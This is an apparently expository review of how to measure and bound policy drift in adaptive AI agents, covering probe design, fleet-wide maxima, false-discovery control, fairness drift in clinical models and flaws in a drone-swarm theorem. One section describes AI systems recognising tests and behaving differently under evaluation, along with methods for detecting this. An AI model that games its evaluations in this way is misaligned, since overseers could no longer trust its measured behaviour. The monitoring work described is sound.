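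Renewing the reference loses the direct link to the original evaluation. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a bridge test that compares the new reference with the old one on fresh samples. The new reference is adopted only if any loss of performance is within a stated tolerance. These tolerances add up with each renewal. If the operator has renewed the reference four times with a tolerance of 0.02, and accepts versions up to 0.05 below the current reference, the system could be up to 4 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.13 below the original. This bound holds only if the scoring method and the distribution of tasks stay the same throughout. Lonkar supports the scheme with proofs and a simulation but does not test it on a real agent.

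An operator who also keeps the original snapshot can measure the total change directly. That measurement is usually more informative than the bound, which is calculated from the worst case at every renewal.

### Where probe inputs come from

| Source of probes | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Past traffic | Change on the requests users used to make, with the same inputs each time | New kinds of request, and situations that the system's new behaviour creates |
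| Current traffic | Change on the requests users make now | Situations that have become rare, and a clean comparison between dates |
| Chosen dangerous cases | Change in rare situations where a mistake would be serious | How often those situations arise, and dangers that nobody thought of |

The best evidence on past traffic comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a chosen user message and had a new model write the next response. They used the results to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. For kinds of disallowed content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of cases. A set of deliberately difficult prompts gave the correct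 direction in 54% of cases, which is close to chance.

The difficult prompts had previously led a model to misbehave. Such a set probably exaggerates how much later models have improved, because it includes cases where the earlier model failed by chance but omits cases where only the later one fails. Williams and colleagues still consider difficult prompts crucial for stress-testing, since ordinary traffic may contain hardly any of the most dangerous situations.

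Old conversations were a smaller source of error than one might expect. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate of one kind of cheating, but it came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. However, these were separate releases of a chatbot, and an adaptive agent may change its own situation much more.

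Old probes can miss a change in behavior because a system's outputs affect its later inputs. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish between users reacting to what a system does and the system choosing its own next input, for example by calling a tool. Suppose an agent never used to open a company's customer database, but now opens it in 1% of sessions and deletes records in half of those. If all the old probes stop before the database is open, the measured total variation is only 0.01, and no probe tests whether the agent would delete anything. Williams and colleagues replaced only one response per conversation, so their method has the same gap in principle, although simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their predictions in early experiments.

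Probes from current traffic would include sessions with the database open, and the operator can run both the reference snapshot and the current version on them to compare what each would do. But the mix of requests affects average drift, just as it affects tool frequencies in action logs. The average can rise just because users send more of the requests on which the two versions differ most. It therefore makes sense to run a fixed set of past requests alongside a sample of current ones.

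The choice of period matters too. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period of past traffic to get broad coverage, but later concluded that the most recent data might have been better. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than they changed when a new model replaced it, perhaps partly because OpenAI also changed the system prompts.

### What a random sample misses

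If a kind of situation makes up 0.1% of traffic, the chance that 1,000 independent random probes all miss it is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. With 3,000 probes, the chance falls to about 0.05. If there are 20 such kinds of situation, a set of 1,000 probes will miss about seven of them on average.

One example of a rare type of request is not enough to make a change visible in the average. If the system behaves completely differently on one probe in 1,000 and the same on the rest, the average total variation is 0.001. An operator who knows about the rare type can select, say, 100 examples of it and report their drift separately. To estimate the average over all traffic, the operator then gives these examples a combined weight of 0.1%, their true share of traffic.

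Adding more probes doesn't help with situations that the sampling excludes. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allowed it, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. A larger sample would still have given them no direct evidence of how a model handles an attached contract.

### When the system learns the probes

Probes stop being a fair sample once the system has learned from them. This can happen by accident if the software that collects training data treats the probes as ordinary requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose suspending learning at regular intervals for testing. If the system stores what it learns in an external memory, the operator can run the probes on a copy and then delete the copy, so that no trace of the test remains.

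The results can also affect the system indirectly. If engineers try 20 versions of an update and keep the one with the least drift on the probes, that version will probably drift more on other inputs than on the probes. Lonkar therefore counts a sample as used up once its results have influenced a candidate update, and requires fresh samples for the next one, which takes a lot of data. In a simulation with an unbiased evaluator, only 52.6% of the beneficial updates were accepted with 5,000 fresh comparisons per update for each metric, but all were accepted with 20,000. A system that updates every five hours would need 96,000 comparisons a day for each metric at the higher number, not counting the samples needed to check the evaluator.

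A system may also learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them, even if it has never seen the particular probes. Drift on the probes would then no longer indicate drift in use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes two ways to check for this. One is to show a model a test transcript and a real one in random order and ask which is the test. The other is to load a single transcript as if the model had just taken part in it, then ask whether it was a test. If a new version picks out the probes much more reliably than the reference snapshot did, the operator has reason to distrust the probe results. A poor score is only weak evidence that a model can't recognise tests, because it might recognise them without reporting it.

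Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. This is a reason to draw probes from past traffic. However, models can probably recognise invented dangerous cases most easily, and those cases are also the hardest to replace with real ones.

A held-out set of probes can reveal whether the system has adapted to the regular ones. The operator draws both sets from the same source but runs the held-out one rarely and doesn't use it to choose updates. If drift is 0.02 on the regular probes and 0.10 on the held-out ones, the system has probably adapted to the regular set.

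Replacing the probes regularly also helps, but makes measurements harder to compare. If drift varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between the averages of two random sets of 1,000 probes has a standard deviation of about 0.0045, so a change of 0.005 between measurements could easily come from the new probes. An operator who has kept the old snapshots can run them on the new set and recalculate the whole history. An outsider who saved only the old responses can't do this, and it isn't possible for probes that depend on a website or database that has since changed.

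## Taking the maximum over agents, situations and subgroups

Testing an agent on a thousand probe inputs gives a thousand readings of policy drift. A company that runs a separate adaptive copy of its agent for each customer gets a thousand readings per copy. People who have to act on the readings need a few summary figures, usually an average or a maximum, and whether a system appears to have drifted can depend on which one they use.

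Bychkov (2026), in *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms*, takes maxima over both agents and situations. The paper is a mathematical study of a swarm of N drones. Each drone keeps adjusting its own weights, and one shared policy coordinates the group. Three of the paper's four measures of drift between times t1 and t2 are maxima:

- weight drift: D_w(t1, t2) = max over agents i of ‖w_i(t2) − w_i(t1)‖
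- embedding drift: D_φ(t1, t2) = max over agents i of ‖φ(w_i(t2)) − φ(w_i(t1))‖
- policy drift: D_π(t1, t2) = max over states s of the total variation between the policies at t1 and t2 in s

w_i is the list of drone i's weights, and φ converts those weights into a shorter list of numbers that describes the drone to the coordinating policy. Embedding drift is a special case of representation drift that needs no probe inputs, because φ depends only on the weights. A state is a situation in which the policy has to choose an action. The fourth measure tracks a single set of settings that govern how the drones learn, so it needs no maximum.

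### Limits that cover every member

Theorems tend to use maxima because a limit on the largest value is a limit on all of them. If D_w is at most 0.1, no drone's weights have moved by more than 0.1, and later steps of a proof can use this limit for every drone. Bychkov's results on how drift spreads through the swarm depend on this.

A limit on the average drift is much weaker than a limit on the maximum. If 100 drones have drifted by 0.1 on average, one of them could have drifted by 10 while the others did not drift at all. In general, one member of a group of N can drift by up to N times the mean.

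For situations, even that weak limit disappears, because a situation can be arbitrarily rare. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a short example. Suppose a language model meets a certain context with probability p, and the KL between two versions is 1 in that context and 0 everywhere else. The maximum is 1 and the average is p, so even a very low average puts no limit on the maximum.

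Like total variation, the maximum obeys the triangle inequality, so the sum of the maxima for successive updates is an upper bound on the maximum overall change. The bound can be loose even if no agent moves back, because a different agent may move furthest in each update. If only agent 1 moves in the first week and only agent 2 in the second, each by 0.1, the sum is 0.2, although no agent has moved by more than 0.1.

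### What the average and the maximum hide

Suppose 99 of 100 agents have a policy drift of 0.01 and the other has a drift of 1.0, meaning it never does what its reference snapshot would have done. The mean is (99 × 0.01 + 1.0)/100 = 0.0199. It would be the same if every agent had drifted by 0.0199, so an operator watching only the mean couldn't tell the two cases apart.

| 100 agents | Mean | Maximum | 95th percentile | Mean of worst five | Agents above 0.1 |
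|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 1.0, the rest at 0.01 | 0.0199 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.208 | 1 |
| All at 0.0199 | 0.0199 | 0.0199 | 0.0199 | 0.0199 | 0 |
| Ten at 1.0, the rest at 0.01 | 0.109 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 |

The maximum shows that one agent has gone wrong, but it would be the same if ten agents, or all 100, had gone wrong. The 95th percentile (here the 95th value in ascending order) rises only when more than five agents have changed, so it doesn't show a single outlier. The mean of the worst five rises when one agent changes and rises further if others do too. Counting the agents above a limit is the most direct way to measure how many have changed, but someone has to choose the limit.

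None of these columns shows the direction of the drift, because a norm or a divergence discards it. If 100 agents each moved their weights by 0.1, every column would be the same whether they moved in the same direction or in random directions. The length of their average change distinguishes the two cases, because it would be 0.1 if they moved together and about 0.01 if their directions were random.

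Small changes can matter when many agents change in the same direction. If 1,000 customer-service agents each raise their refund rate from 10% to 11%, the largest total variation is only 0.01, but the company pays for 10% more refunds.

The maximum is also poor at detecting a small rise in every agent's drift. Suppose each of 100 readings has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and every agent's true drift rises by 0.5. The average rises by five times its own noise, which is only 0.1. The expected maximum also rises by 0.5, from about 2.5 to 3.0, but the maximum already varies by about 0.43 from one check to the next. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, mention older methods that pool moderate evidence from many streams of data. These methods can raise an alarm sooner because they do not have to decide which streams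 have changed.

### The maximum grows with the number of readings

With more agents, at least one reading is more likely to be high by luck. The table assumes that nothing has changed and that every agent's reading is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (sigma).

| Number of agents | Expected maximum | Chance that a 3-sigma alarm fires falsely in one check | Threshold for a 1% chance |
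|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.3% | 3.09 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 13% | 3.72 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 74% | 4.26 |

A single reading exceeds 3 sigma with probability 0.00135, so the chance that at least one of N readings does so is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)^N. A threshold that is reliable in a pilot with ten agents would give a false alarm in about three checks out of four once the fleet reached 1,000. As the fleet grew, the largest reading would rise from about 1.5 to 3.2 sigma, which could easily be mistaken for drift.

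The simplest remedy is to let the threshold depend on N, the number of agents. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by N, so with 1,000 agents and a 1% limit, each agent may exceed the threshold by chance only once in 100,000 checks. The loss of sensitivity is modest, since going from 10 agents to 1,000 raises the threshold by about 38%.

These thresholds depend on the far tail of the normal distribution, which real drift readings may not follow. Distances, for example, can't be negative and often have a long upper tail. Agents are also not independent if they receive the same central updates or answer the same probes. The Bonferroni correction still keeps the false-alarm rate below its limit when readings are correlated, but the threshold may be higher than necessary. In the extreme case where all the readings rise and fall together, 1,000 agents produce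 no more false alarms than one.

An operator can avoid both assumptions by estimating the null distribution of the maximum directly. The operator records the fleet's largest reading in each of several hundred checks during which nothing of concern happened, then sets the threshold at, say, the 99th percentile of those values. The threshold has to be recalculated if the fleet grows. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) uses simulation in a similar way for checks repeated over time, and sets thresholds that limit the chance of any false alarm within a moving window.

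In a large fleet of unchanged agents, the 95th percentile stays near 1.64 and the mean of the worst 5% stays near 2.06 however many agents there are, whereas the maximum keeps growing. The mean of the worst five agents also grows, because five is a shrinking share of the fleet. But 5% of 1,000 agents is 50, so dozens of agents could change completely without affecting the 95th percentile. A quantile is a reasonable summary when each agent can do only limited damage. When a single bad agent could cause a disaster, the operator still needs the maximum, with a suitable threshold.

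### Naming the agents that changed

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. An operator who plans to inspect every flagged agent may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged agents that haven't changed. At a rate of 5%, a list of 20 flagged agents would contain about one false entry on average.

The standard method for this is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the agents' p-values from smallest to largest, where an agent's p-value is the probability of a reading at least as high as its own if nothing had changed. It then finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.05/N, and flags the first k agents. Suppose that ten of 100 agents have a p-value of 0.004 and the others have much larger ones. Bonferroni at 5% requires a p-value of at most 0.0005, so it flags none of them. Benjamini-Hochberg flags all ten,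 because 0.004 is below 10 × 0.05/100 = 0.005.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that neither kind of guarantee holds if the operator keeps checking until the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose a monitor raises its first false alarm after 10,000 checks on average. If no agent ever changes, it will still raise an alarm eventually, and every agent it flags will be a false discovery. An operator who stops at the first alarm therefore has a false discovery rate of 100% in that case, however long the average wait.

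Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose dividing the error by the expected length of monitoring. If this ratio is at most α, the error is at most αB for any stopping rule that averages B checks or fewer. To keep the false discovery rate at most 5% over an expected 100 checks, the operator would set α to 0.0005. Their version of Benjamini-Hochberg meets this limit without requiring the agents to be independent, and in their experiments it reported more true changes than their version of Bonferroni. As in the worked example, evidence from several agents lowers the threshold that each must reach.

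### Situations that nobody sampled

Bychkov's definition of policy drift takes the maximum over every situation a language model might encounter. This maximum is rarely possible to compute because nobody can list all those situations, though an operator can list every agent in a fleet.

Reinforcement learning ran into this problem a decade ago. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, wanted to guarantee that each training step improves a policy. They proved that

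η(new) ≥ L(new) − [4εγ/(1 − γ)²] · α²

where η is the true expected reward and L is an estimate of it made with situations the old policy visited. α is the largest total variation between the old and new policies in any state, γ is the discount on future rewards, and ε is the largest amount by which any action is better or worse than the old policy's average. If γ is 0.99, the factor in brackets is 39,600ε. Even an α of 0.01 then subtracts about 4ε from the guaranteed reward, so a method that followed the theorem to the letter would take tiny steps.

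To get a practical method, Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on KL, which allows larger steps. Limiting KL in every state would have required too many constraints, so they limited the average KL over the states the old policy visited.

They could test the version with the maximum on only one task, balancing a pole on a cart, with a policy of six parameters. It learned somewhat more slowly than the version with the average, and they concluded that the two limits have a similar effect. That was good enough for training a simulated robot to walk, but the test measured how fast the policy learned, so it gives no evidence that a limit on the average prevents large changes in rare states. The average is still the usual choice, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) also substitutes it for the maximum "for tractability".

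Li and colleagues return to the maximum for language models. Their method computes the KL at every token of a sampled response and leaves the whole response out of training if the KL at any token exceeds a limit. They also show how little the classical theory guarantees for long responses. With 4,096 tokens and a maximum KL of only 0.0001 per token, the classical bound on the error in the estimated improvement is 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. Their own best bound for this example is much smaller, between 4.1 and 8.2 depending on what else is known about the two policies, but it still exceeds the entire range of the reward.

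Checking every token of a sampled response still misses the responses that weren't sampled. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) defines maximum total variation over the whole state space but estimates it from the states in a batch. If the readings are exact, the batch maximum cannot exceed the true maximum. The batch maximum also tends to rise with batch size, so a maximum over 1,000 probes is not comparable with one over 10,000.

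A sampled maximum does support a weaker claim about a high quantile of drift. If 1,000 independent random probes all have a drift of at most 0.1, we can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.3% of traffic has a drift above 0.1. This puts no limit on how large the drift is in that 0.3%.

Sampling noise raises the measured maximum. Suppose an agent's policy hasn't changed between versions, it issues refunds in 10% of cases on every probe, and the operator estimates each version's rate from 50 actions per probe. The difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.06, so the largest difference over 1,000 probes will be around 0.2. A reported maximum can be too low because the probes missed a rare situation, or too high because of sampling error. Reading the model's probabilities directly is particularly valuable for an update gate that accepts or rejects updates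 according to their worst probe.

### Small and overlapping subgroups

An operator can also average drift within groups, such as users of one language or requests of one type, and compare the groups. This falls between averaging over everything and taking the single worst probe. An average drift of 0.02 over all traffic could mean 0.02 in every group, or 0.2 in a group that sends a tenth of the requests and zero in the rest.

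Drift estimates for small groups are noisy. If drift varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the average is 0.001 for 10,000 probes and 0.02 for 25. With 20 groups of 25 probes each, the highest group average will be about 0.037 above the true value even if all the groups have drifted equally. Ranking groups by raw drift therefore tends to put small groups at both the top and the bottom.

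Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each group's reading towards the overall average, most strongly where the data are thin. The usual estimate is

overall average + weight × (group reading − overall average), with weight = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

where τ is the standard deviation of true drift between groups, σ is the standard deviation between inputs within a group, and n is the number of probes in the group. Let τ = 0.02, σ = 0.1 and the overall average be 0.02. A group with 25 probes and a reading of 0.10 has a weight of 0.5, so its estimate is 0.06. A group with 10,000 probes and a reading of 0.07 has a weight of almost 1 and stays at 0.07. The larger group now ranks first.

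Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, but if the small group's drift really is 0.10, the shrunken estimate misses nearly half of it. An operator with probe inputs can do better by writing or collecting several hundred more probes for that group and measuring again.

People also belong to several groups at once. If an operator records two sexes, five age bands and ten languages, there are 17 groups defined by one attribute and 197 counting every combination. Most of the combinations will contain few people. Readings for overlapping groups will be correlated because the groups share members, so a single change among older speakers of one language can raise the figures for several groups. The null distribution of the maximum again accounts for this correlation if the operator calculates it for the same set of groups.

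Checking one attribute at a time can also miss drift. Suppose a loan system's approval rate rises by ten percentage points for young women and older men and falls by ten points for older women and young men. If the four groups are equally large, the rates for women, men, younger people and older people do not change.

### Comparing groups with each other

The largest drift in any group may reflect something that affects everybody. A contrast, the difference between two groups, removes this shared effect. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026) uses contrasts in a simulation of a tutoring program with 10,000 artificial learners. The program estimates each learner's ability from graded answers and sets the next question at that level. Learners improve most when a question matches their true ability.

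All the learners start with the same distribution of ability, averaging 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one group, a fifth of the learners, the grader marks 5% of correct answers as wrong, as an AI grader might do with answers in second-language English. The program then underestimates these learners' ability and gives them easier questions. They learn less as a result, which makes the low estimate look correct.

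After 100 questions, the misgraded group's average ability was 0.884, compared with 0.922 for the others. The program's estimates were much lower, at 0.593 and 0.682, because they lag behind anyone who is improving. The average distance between estimated and true ability was 0.268 for the misgraded group and 0.236 for the rest. Taking the maximum over the two groups would give 0.268, most of which is unrelated to the grading errors. The difference of 0.032 between the groups isolates the effect of those errors much better. With an error-free grader, the differences between the groups were practically zero.

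(Kamalov and colleagues use "drift" for the distance between the program's estimate and the truth, rather than between two versions of the program. What changes is the stored estimate for each learner, while the rules for updating it stay the same.)

A contrast between groups can also shrink because both groups do worse. Thompson sampling, an alternative way of choosing questions, halved the ability gap from 0.038 to 0.019, but it lowered ability in both groups, to 0.836 in the misgraded group and 0.856 in the others. A method designed to retest learners who seemed stuck cut the gap to 0.003 and raised both groups above 0.97. Distinguishing these outcomes requires each group's ability level as well as the gap.

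The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how common or how large it is in real tutoring. Kamalov and colleagues support the 5% error rate with a pilot test of three open language models as graders, using 40 correct answers, each written in both standard and second-language English. One model rejected two of the second-language versions, and the other two rejected none. The 5% is the maximum over the three graders, and their average was 1.7%. A difference of two answers in 40 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). The model that rejected two answers was also less confident in the second-language versions, which is somewhat better evidence of a real effect (p = 0.043).

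### Fairness drift in clinical models

Medicine has longer records from real people. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as performance drift that differs between subpopulations, and calls for tests of how fairness measures change over time.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for emerging bias using records of 1.74 million operations at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, following the design of a risk calculator that surgeons already use. They then tested the models on each quarter's records from 2014 to 2023. They did this once with the original models and once with models recalibrated whenever a detector found that their predicted risks had become less accurate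 for patients as a whole. The death model was recalibrated twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

Data drift alone can produce fairness drift. The original models never changed, so their system drift was zero. Their accuracy was 9 to 12.5 percentage points higher for women than for men at the start, and this gap widened in all three models.

Updating the models brought the accuracy gap between the sexes back to nearly its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for deaths and made no difference for pneumonia. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for White ones. Updating improved accuracy for both groups but didn't close the gap that had opened.

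Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, showed a different pattern. The original pneumonia model became worse calibrated for men while staying stable for women, which narrowed the gap between them. The updates helped men more than women, and in later years the updated model had a larger gap than the original. Davis and colleagues think the updates favoured men because men had about ten times as many operations in the data. An adaptive system that learns mainly from its largest group of users could develop the same imbalance.

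Even this dataset was too small for some groups. It includes 11,396 operations on Native American patients over the 39-quarter test period. At the overall death rate of about 1%, that is around three deaths a quarter, far too few to track a model's accuracy. Davis and colleagues compared only Black and White patients for this reason. Researchers studying a language model could solve this problem by running more probes, which isn't possible with surgical deaths.

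They did not correct for multiple tests either, but described the work as exploratory and used a stricter significance level of 0.01. If they tested the trend in all nine performance measures, for three outcomes, two group comparisons and two versions of each model, they ran 108 tests, and about one would be significant by chance. The accuracy gap between the sexes widened in all three original models, so that result is unlikely to be due to chance. A trend in only one measure for one outcome deserves much less confidence.

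## How drift passes from weights to representations to policy

If an operator knows how much a change in the weights can change the representations, and how much that can change the policy, then a limit on weight drift also limits drift in representations and policy, even in untested situations. Bychkov's study of drone swarms extends this reasoning to lost reward. The steps from weights to policy are sound, given their assumptions, but the final limit on lost reward is larger than any loss the swarm could suffer, and its proof has gaps.

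### Lipschitz constants

A function f has a Lipschitz bound K if ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K·‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y. The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. For f(x) = 3x, it is 3. The function f(x) = x² has no finite constant over all numbers, because its slope grows without limit, but between −5 and 5 its constant is 10.

When one function feeds another, together they can amplify a change by at most the product of their individual bounds. In the toy recommender, h1 = w1·x1 and h2 = w2·x2, and no reader's x1 or x2 exceeds 1, so the activations move no further than the weights do, and the bound for this step is 1. The score is h1 − h2, and the logistic function that turns it into a probability has a slope of at most 1/4, so the bound for the second step is √2/4, or 0.354. Raising w1 by 1 can therefore change the policy by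 at most 1 × 0.354 × 1 = 0.354 for any reader. The largest actual change was 0.150.

### Three levels of learning in one swarm

In Bychkov's numerical example, each drone adjusts its weights every 20 milliseconds using a Hebbian rule, which changes a connection according to the activity at its two ends, without an error signal. Reinforcement learning updates the coordinating policy every 2 seconds, and a meta-learning step adjusts the Hebbian rule's settings every 20 seconds.

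The encoder φ computes embeddings from the drones' weights, and the policy takes these embeddings as input. The policy's inputs therefore change whenever the drones learn, even if nothing outside the swarm has changed. The policy also sends the drones a signal that speeds up or slows down their learning, so its output affects its own later inputs.

Bychkov assumes that the encoder has a Lipschitz constant L_φ. For each drone i,

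‖φ(w_i(t2)) − φ(w_i(t1))‖ ≤ L_φ · ‖w_i(t2) − w_i(t1)‖ ≤ L_φ · D_w

where D_w is the largest weight drift of any drone. This holds for every drone, including the one whose embedding moved furthest, so D_φ ≤ L_φ·D_w. A second assumption is that in every state, the total variation between two policies is at most L_π times the distance between the embeddings they receive. Together they give

D_π ≤ L_π · D_φ ≤ L_π · L_φ · D_w

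The example sets L_φ = 5 and L_π = 3. One coordination cycle contains 100 Hebbian steps, and the software caps the length of each step at 0.0001. Without this cap, a Hebbian step could be as long as 0.0021.

| Over one cycle of 2 seconds | Weight drift at most | Embedding drift at most | Policy drift at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the step limit | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Without the step limit | 0.21 | 1.05 | 3.15 |

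The bound of 3.15 is above 1, so it is vacuous. The bound of 0.15 does carry information, but it has three limitations.

First, the policy takes all the embeddings as input together. If every drone's embedding moves by 0.05, the combined list moves by √N × 0.05, where N is the number of drones. The bound on policy drift is then 0.47 with ten drones and 1.5 with 100. Second, the original bound covers only one cycle. If drift is measured from a fixed snapshot, even that bound grows by 0.15 per cycle and passes 1 after seven cycles, or 14 seconds, though Bychkov points out that the steps may partly cancel. Third, the policy also changes through its own updates. Bychkov requires a limit on each update but doesn't give its value.

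### From policy drift to lost reward

A small change in policy can cost a lot of reward, because one different action may affect everything that follows. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact formula for the effect, the performance difference lemma. They state it for discounted rewards. The lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* gives the version for a fixed number of steps H, which is easier to follow:

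J(new) − J(old) = Σ E[A_old(s_t, a_t)], summed over steps t = 1 to H

J is the expected total reward, and the states s_t and actions a_t come from running the new policy. The advantage A_old(s, a) is how much better action a is than the old policy's average in state s, if the old policy chooses all later actions.

To see why this works, suppose the new policy acts for the first few steps and the old one acts for the rest. Moving the switch one step later changes the expected reward by the advantage of the action at that step. Moving it from the beginning to the end replaces the old policy with the new one, so the total change is the sum of these advantages.

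Suppose a drone earns a reward of 1 for each of ten steps it stays in formation. If it leaves, it can't return and earns nothing more. The old policy always stays and earns 10. The new one leaves with probability 0.15 at each step, so the total variation between the policies is 0.15 while the drone is in formation. The new policy earns 0.85 + 0.85² + … + 0.85¹⁰ = 4.55 on average, a loss of 5.45. The lemma gives the same answer. Leaving has an advantage of −10 at the first step, −9 at the second and so on, and weighting each advantage by the probability of leaving at that step gives a total of −5.45.

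Bychkov uses a different bound for the main part of the calculation, limiting the loss to 2 × H × (total variation) × (largest reward per step). Here that is 2 × 10 × 0.15 × 1 = 3. But the drone loses 5.45, or 5.15 with the paper's discount of 0.99, so the bound is wrong. Its proof accounts for the new policy taking different actions at each step but doesn't account for it also reaching different states.

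A correct bound must include both effects. If the total variation is at most ε in every state, the two policies can make identical choices through step t with probability at least (1 − ε)^t. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss at step t is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Over ten steps with ε = 0.15, the total loss is at most 5.45, so the formation example is the worst possible case.

### Trust-region bounds

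The lemma also explains why the bound by Schulman and colleagues contains the square of the drift. Their estimate L uses only states the old policy visited, so it is wrong only to the extent that the new policy both acts differently and reaches different states.

The calculation by Li and colleagues makes the square visible. Let ε be the largest total variation at any token of a response with T tokens, and let the reward for the whole response lie between 0 and 1. Each earlier token can shift the distribution of contexts by at most ε, so by token t it has shifted by at most (t − 1)ε. In any one context, the new policy's choice of token changes the expected reward by at most 2ε. Multiplying these, with another factor of 2 from a standard inequality, and adding over all tokens gives

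error ≤ 4ε² · Σ (t − 1) = 2T(T − 1)ε²

The bound is below 1 for ten steps only if ε is less than about 0.075, and for 4,096 tokens only if ε is less than 0.00017. In the example that gave 1,677, ε was about 0.007. The bound was that large partly because (t − 1)ε grows past 1 after about 140 tokens. Capping it at 1 lowers the bound to 114, which is still useless for a reward of at most 1.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version with the maximum and another with an average:

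J(new) − J(old) ≥ L′ − 2ξT(T − 1)·D_max²

J(new) − J(old) ≥ L′ − 4ξ·D̄

L′ is the predicted improvement, ξ is the largest absolute reward, and D_max is the largest total variation at any token. D̄ is the total variation summed over the tokens of a response and then averaged over responses from the old policy.

Qi and colleagues describe the second bound as tighter for long responses, but that depends on how the drift is spread across tokens. If every token has the same total variation, the second bound is tighter only when both error terms exceed 8ξ. Neither bound is informative at that size, because no two policies can differ in reward by more than 2ξ. If a single token in a 4,096-token response has a total variation of 0.05 and the rest have none, the second error term is 0.2ξ and the first is about 84,000ξ.

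The same reasoning gives a simpler bound for monitoring. If we pair the random choices of two versions as closely as possible, they write different responses to a prompt with probability at most D̄. Their average scores therefore differ by at most D̄, for any score between 0 and 1. If responses have 500 tokens and the total variation averages 0.0001 per token, the difference is at most 0.05. When the score is whether a response is harmful, this limits the change in the harm rate to five percentage points, which is too coarse for a rare harm.

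### Testing the total-error theorem

Bychkov's main theorem concerns the difference between the reward of an optimal swarm and that of the actual one. The bound has three parts, for a single Hebbian step, a coordination cycle and a meta-learning update. The coordination part dominates:

2 · H · L_π · (L_GNN · √N · 0.05 + 0.05) · R_max

The horizon H is ten coordination cycles, and the largest reward R_max is 1. The network that combines information from the drones has a Lipschitz constant L_GNN of 4. The first 0.05 is the embedding drift, and the second is the encoder's approximation error. For ten drones, the bracketed term is 0.682, so the policy change in the formula is 3 × 0.682, or about 2.05.

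| Drones | Policy change in the formula | Bound on total error | Largest possible return | Bound divided by return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.05 | 47.2 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 3.44 | 75.1 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 6.15 | 129.3 | 10 | 12.9 |

All three policy changes are above 1, but a total variation cannot exceed 1. Replacing them with 1 gives a coordination part of 20. If rewards range from −1 to 1, 20 is the largest possible difference in total reward between any two policies over ten steps.

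Bychkov's conclusion that larger swarms compensate for drift relies on comparing returns and bounds that are on different scales. Bychkov compares the bounds with optimal returns of 100, 300 and 1,000, so the possible loss falls from 47.2% of the optimum for ten drones to 12.9% for 100. These returns add up the rewards of all the drones, while the bounds assume a reward of at most 1 per step for the whole swarm. If the reward is a sum over N drones, R_max is N and the bound also grows N-fold. The ratios then match those in the last column, which get worse as the swarm grows.

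A stricter step limit alone would not fix this. Even with no embedding drift, the approximation error adds 3 to the bound and the meta-learning part adds 6, when the highest possible return is 10.

The part for a single Hebbian step is 0.30, which is probably too low because it assumes that no action has an advantage above 1. That is correct in Kakade and Langford's version, where values are averages per step, but the loss is then also a per-step average and can't be added to a total over ten steps. On the scale of total reward, a discount of 0.99 allows advantages of up to 100, which would raise this part to 30.

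### The gap to the optimum

Even with correct numbers, the proof would not establish what the theorem claims. Let J* be the optimal return and t0 the start of a cycle. The total error at time t is

J* − J(t) = [J* − J(t0)] + [J(t0) − J(t)]

The proof bounds the second bracket by adding up limits on how much learning can disturb the policy. It doesn't bound the first, which is the distance from the optimum when the cycle began. If we switch off all learning and give the swarm a perfect encoder, every term in the bound is zero, so the theorem would imply that the swarm is optimal, however bad its frozen policy is.

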